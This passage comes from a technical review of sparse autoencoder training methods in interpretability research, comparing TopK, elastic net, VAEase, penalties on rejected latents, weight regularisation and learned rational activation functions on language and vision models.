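| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3%, 6.6% | 0.68, 0.63 |
| | 32 | 13.9%, 1.3% | 0.76, 0.72 |
| | 128 | 12.0%, 3.1% | 0.90, 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0%, 55.4% | 0.51, 0.20 |
| | 64 | 80.2%, 45.0% | 0.58, 0.40 |
| | 128 | 80.3%, 39.3% | 0.66, 0.47 |

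On both language models, TopK reconstructed activations better at every level of sparsity. On Llama at an L0 near 128, TopK with about 26,000 live latents explained more of the variance than the adaptive elastic net with about 80,000. When the artificial directions had no common component, all the methods worked reasonably well, and the adaptive elastic net had no dead latents.

The comparison of dead latents is unfair to TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues ran TopK without its usual auxiliary loss, and they don't mention initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. OpenAI had used both measures to keep most latents alive in a much larger dictionary. Chaudhry and colleagues left them out deliberately to see which method could do without them, but a researcher choosing a method would use TopK with them.

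The experiments are also a weak test of the theory, because the theory is about L1 and the main comparisons are with TopK. The plain elastic net is a more informative comparison, since it has the same squared term and limit on sensitivity as the adaptive elastic net. On Pythia it gave more than 200 active latents per token, so stabilising the best code was not enough to produce a usable autoencoder. Higher coherence also did not mean more dead latents. On Pythia at an L0 near 32, the 90th percentile of coherence was 0.63 for the adaptive elastic net and 0.33 for TopK, yet the adaptive elastic net had far fewer dead latents.

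The squared term may explain the poor reconstructions on Llama. The term's published coefficient is 0.0001, but the published errors are averages over the activation's 4,096 entries. If the training loss uses the same average, α in the formula above is about 0.8, and a latent that is the only one active loses 45% of its value before the L1 penalty is applied.

Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether the extra live latents were interpretable. They acknowledge that some latents in such a large dictionary may be inactive because the 400 million training tokens contained too few examples of rare features.

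### What a one-pass encoder can't compute

An encoder can fail to find the best code even when that code is stable and there is no sparsity penalty. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study activations that combine at most K features (K ≥ 2) from a dictionary with more features than dimensions. They prove that no encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can recover every such code, even under conditions where the true code can be recovered in principle. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

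Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show the problem. Let the first be (1, 0). Any activation (x₁, x₂) is a non-negative combination of at most two of the directions, and the correct value of the first latent is

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x_1 + \frac{|x_2|}{\sqrt{3}}\right).$$

The correct value depends on |x₂|, because the first direction can combine with a neighbour on either side. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK latents are all straight-line functions of the activation wherever they are active, so they can't reproduce the bend in |x₂| at x₂ = 0. The directions here are far from parallel, and the correct code never changes more than 1.4 times as fast as the activation, so extreme sensitivity doesn't explain the encoder's failure.

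The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and it concerns all possible sparse combinations. O'Neill and colleagues say their result is compatible with earlier work showing that ReLU autoencoders can recover the features under particular assumptions about the data. A natural remedy is an encoder with a hidden layer, which can compute bends like this one. O'Neill and colleagues report that such encoders found more accurate codes on artificial data and could give more interpretable features on GPT-2. But a stronger encoder brings back the worry that it might find features the language model can't use.

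### Poor solutions without a penalty

Training can also stop at a poor dictionary for reasons unrelated to L1. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss that contains only squared reconstruction error. They simplify it by assuming features are so rare that they almost always occur alone.

Tang and colleagues call the simplified loss piecewise biconvex. As long as each latent stays active on the same set of features, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, but it is not convex in both together. The loss changes form whenever a latent becomes active or inactive on a feature.

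Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, of which only the stronger may be active. The first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the dictionary direction (½, ½), and the second is dead. The first latent reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of 0.5 each, so the total error is 1. Changing only its encoder row or only its dictionary direction can't reduce this total.

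Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that similar ones exist for many ways that latents can mix features. A partial minimum need not trap gradient descent, which changes the encoder and decoder together. But in this example no single latent can do better, because one that tracked only the first feature perfectly would also leave a total error of 1. Training can therefore reduce the error only by reviving the dead latent.

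This helps explain why resampling works. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, resampling dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training.

The theory also shows that zero error doesn't guarantee the right features. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries reconstruct every feature perfectly, and some contain none of the true directions. Tang and colleagues therefore propose feature anchoring, which penalizes certain latents for moving away from directions already known to be meaningful. On artificial data with 1,000 features, anchoring increased the share of unanchored features recovered by a TopK autoencoder from 84.9% to 87.6%.

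In the same test, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none of the true features. The average cosine between a true feature and its best match was only 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU, while random directions would give about 0.15 with 16,000 latents in 768 dimensions. Both autoencoders had learned almost nothing, so their failure reflects their training settings more than L1.

### Replacing the penalty with noise

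Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, use random noise to smooth the training problem. Their method, VAEase, modifies the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws its value at random from that distribution. The training loss includes the cost

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

for each latent. The cost is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the latent pure noise. Reducing σ to 0.01, so that the latent can carry precise information, costs about 4.1 however large its mean is. This part of the cost works much like a charge for each active latent, although the μ² term also penalises size.

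In an ordinary variational autoencoder, noise from unused latents would spoil the reconstruction, so the decoder learns to ignore those latents on every input. VAEase multiplies each latent by 1 − σ before decoding, where σ is the standard deviation of that latent's noise on the given input. An unused latent has σ near 1 and contributes almost nothing, while a latent with little noise passes through nearly unchanged, so different inputs can use different latents. The method needs no penalty weight λ because it learns the balance between the KL penalty and the reconstruction error during training.

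Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase can have far fewer local minima than a conventional sparse autoencoder. In a simplified case with d latents and d orthogonal dictionary directions, the VAEase loss for one activation has a single minimum, apart from changes of sign. The conventional loss can have 2^d minima, even with an L1 penalty.

In the conventional loss, these minima come from the L1 penalty combined with a separate penalty on each direction's adjustable length. Together, the two penalties act like a penalty on the latent's contribution raised to the power 2/3, which is concave. If the lengths are fixed at 1, as in the usual recipe, the L1 problem in this simplified case is convex and has one minimum.

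On artificial data made of three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents for the three subspaces. An L1 autoencoder used 10, 11 and 8, and TopK used 10, 10 and 7. Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
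| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

This is a large improvement, but the number of active latents is not quite L0, because Lu and colleagues count only the latents above a threshold chosen to best separate large values from small ones. Latents below the threshold can still contribute to the reconstruction, while TopK sets every latent outside the top 30 to exactly zero. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents meant, so it is unknown whether VAEase gives better features.

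*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change that also avoids setting λ directly. It minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average L1 norm below a chosen limit. The autoencoder reconstructs the differences between pairs of activations, because two texts may differ in only a few concepts. The limit replaces one setting with another, and when it binds, it pushes active latents towards zero just as a penalty would.

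### Penalising the latents that TopK rejects

An L1 penalty can be useful if it acts on the latents left out of the reconstruction. In a TopK autoencoder, the reconstruction error doesn't stop the rejected scores from being nearly as high as the selected ones. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds an L1 penalty on the positive scores that TopK rejects. Each latent then learns to score high only on inputs where it is among the strongest. The penalty doesn't apply to the selected latents, so it doesn't shrink them directly.

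They tested this on embeddings from three vision models, with 8,192 latents. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between images that activate a latent, with more weight on images that activate it strongly. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, with k = 32, the penalty raised the average score on ImageNet from 0.346 to 0.474, and explained variance rose from 0.776 to 0.780. For another model, SigLIP2, the score rose only from 0.586 to 0.594.

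Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to maximise this score on validation data, so an independent check matters. For each latent, they also measured the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among them. For the vision transformer, this share rose from 24% to 38%.

Extending the L1 penalty to the selected latents made reconstruction much worse as λ increased and lowered the best monosemanticity score. Both versions apply the same linear penalty to ReLU outputs, with the same corner at zero, but only the extended version penalizes the latents used for reconstruction. This comparison suggests that the penalty's constant pull toward zero on those latents causes the harm.

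Both versions exempt any latent that TopK selects for none of the inputs in the batch, because the main reconstruction error would not counteract the penalty on such a latent. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this exemption from their penalty on rejected scores, dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 in one test on embeddings from the vision model CLIP.

They also tried penalising the ratio of the scores' L1 norm to their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Halving every score leaves this ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not directly reward shrinking the whole code. The ratio is 2 for the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty is lower when a few latents dominate the code.

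The ratio penalty improved monosemanticity less but made the autoencoder less dependent on k. When Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer latents than in training, reconstruction error rose less than with ordinary TopK. All their results are for image embeddings, so the penalties still need testing on language models.

### Penalising the weights

A smooth penalty can also cause latents to die. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a small penalty on an autoencoder's squared weights. The dictionary directions have a fixed length of 1, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. They hoped it would lead different training runs to learn more of the same features.

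They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three random seeds. The penalty raised the share of living latents with a close match in both encoder and decoder across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained alive by their definition, which requires a latent's encoder row and dictionary direction to be at least roughly aligned.

The penalty is smooth everywhere, yet about 90% of the latents collapsed. This is probably because the penalty keeps shrinking a latent's encoder weights even when TopK doesn't select it, while the main reconstruction error provides no gradient to counter the shrinkage.

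The remaining latents appeared better for steering. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 living latents from each autoencoder, added each one's direction to the model's activations, and asked GPT-5.1 whether the text had moved towards the expected concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it.

The higher figure covers only 185 of the 300 latents, because the other 115 had no valid explanation to test. All 300 latents from the unpenalised autoencoder had one. If those 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, and most of the advantage disappears.

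Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. They did not test this directly by training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents.

### Letting training choose the activation function

The methods above keep a standard activation function or design a new one by hand. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, let training choose its shape. They replace the ReLU with

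$$\phi(z)=C_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{P(z/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(z/C_{\text{in}})}\right),$$

where P and Q are polynomials with learned coefficients, and C_in and C_out are learned scales. Q is always at least 1, so the function never divides by zero. All latents share the same function, which adds only 20 parameters. The outer ReLU remains, so negative outputs still become zero.

They start from a trained autoencoder and choose coefficients that reproduce its activation function, exactly for ReLU and approximately for JumpReLU and TopK. They then train the whole autoencoder for another 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 close to its original value. As a control, they run the same extra training with the activation function frozen.

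The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, for autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. L0 is about 122 for the ReLU autoencoder and about 160 for the others.

| Starting autoencoder | Original error | Activation function frozen | Activation function trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

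For the autoencoder that began with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, almost all the improvement came from changing the activation function. Extra training without the L1 penalty barely helped while the ReLU stayed in place. This supports Rajamanoharan and colleagues' earlier argument that part of the problem is using a ReLU both to determine whether a latent is active and to measure its strength.

The function that Yin and colleagues learned from data is even stronger evidence against blaming the corner. It started as an ordinary ReLU, and training gave it a steep, smooth rise just above zero, more abrupt than a ReLU and close to the jump that JumpReLU has by design.

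The size of the gain depends heavily on L0. With 4,096 latents, replacing the ReLU reduced the error by 25% at an L0 of about 40 and by 63% at about 336. The largest reductions in the main results were 75% on Pythia-160M, with about 500 active latents per token, and 69% on Gemma 2 2B, with about 1,270. Both autoencoders are much denser than most researchers would use. On GPT-2 small, with about 50 active latents, the reduction was only 3%.

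Yin and colleagues did not study interpretability in detail. On eight classification tasks for Pythia-160M, classifiers using the whole dictionary were 93.69% accurate before the change and 93.71% accurate after.
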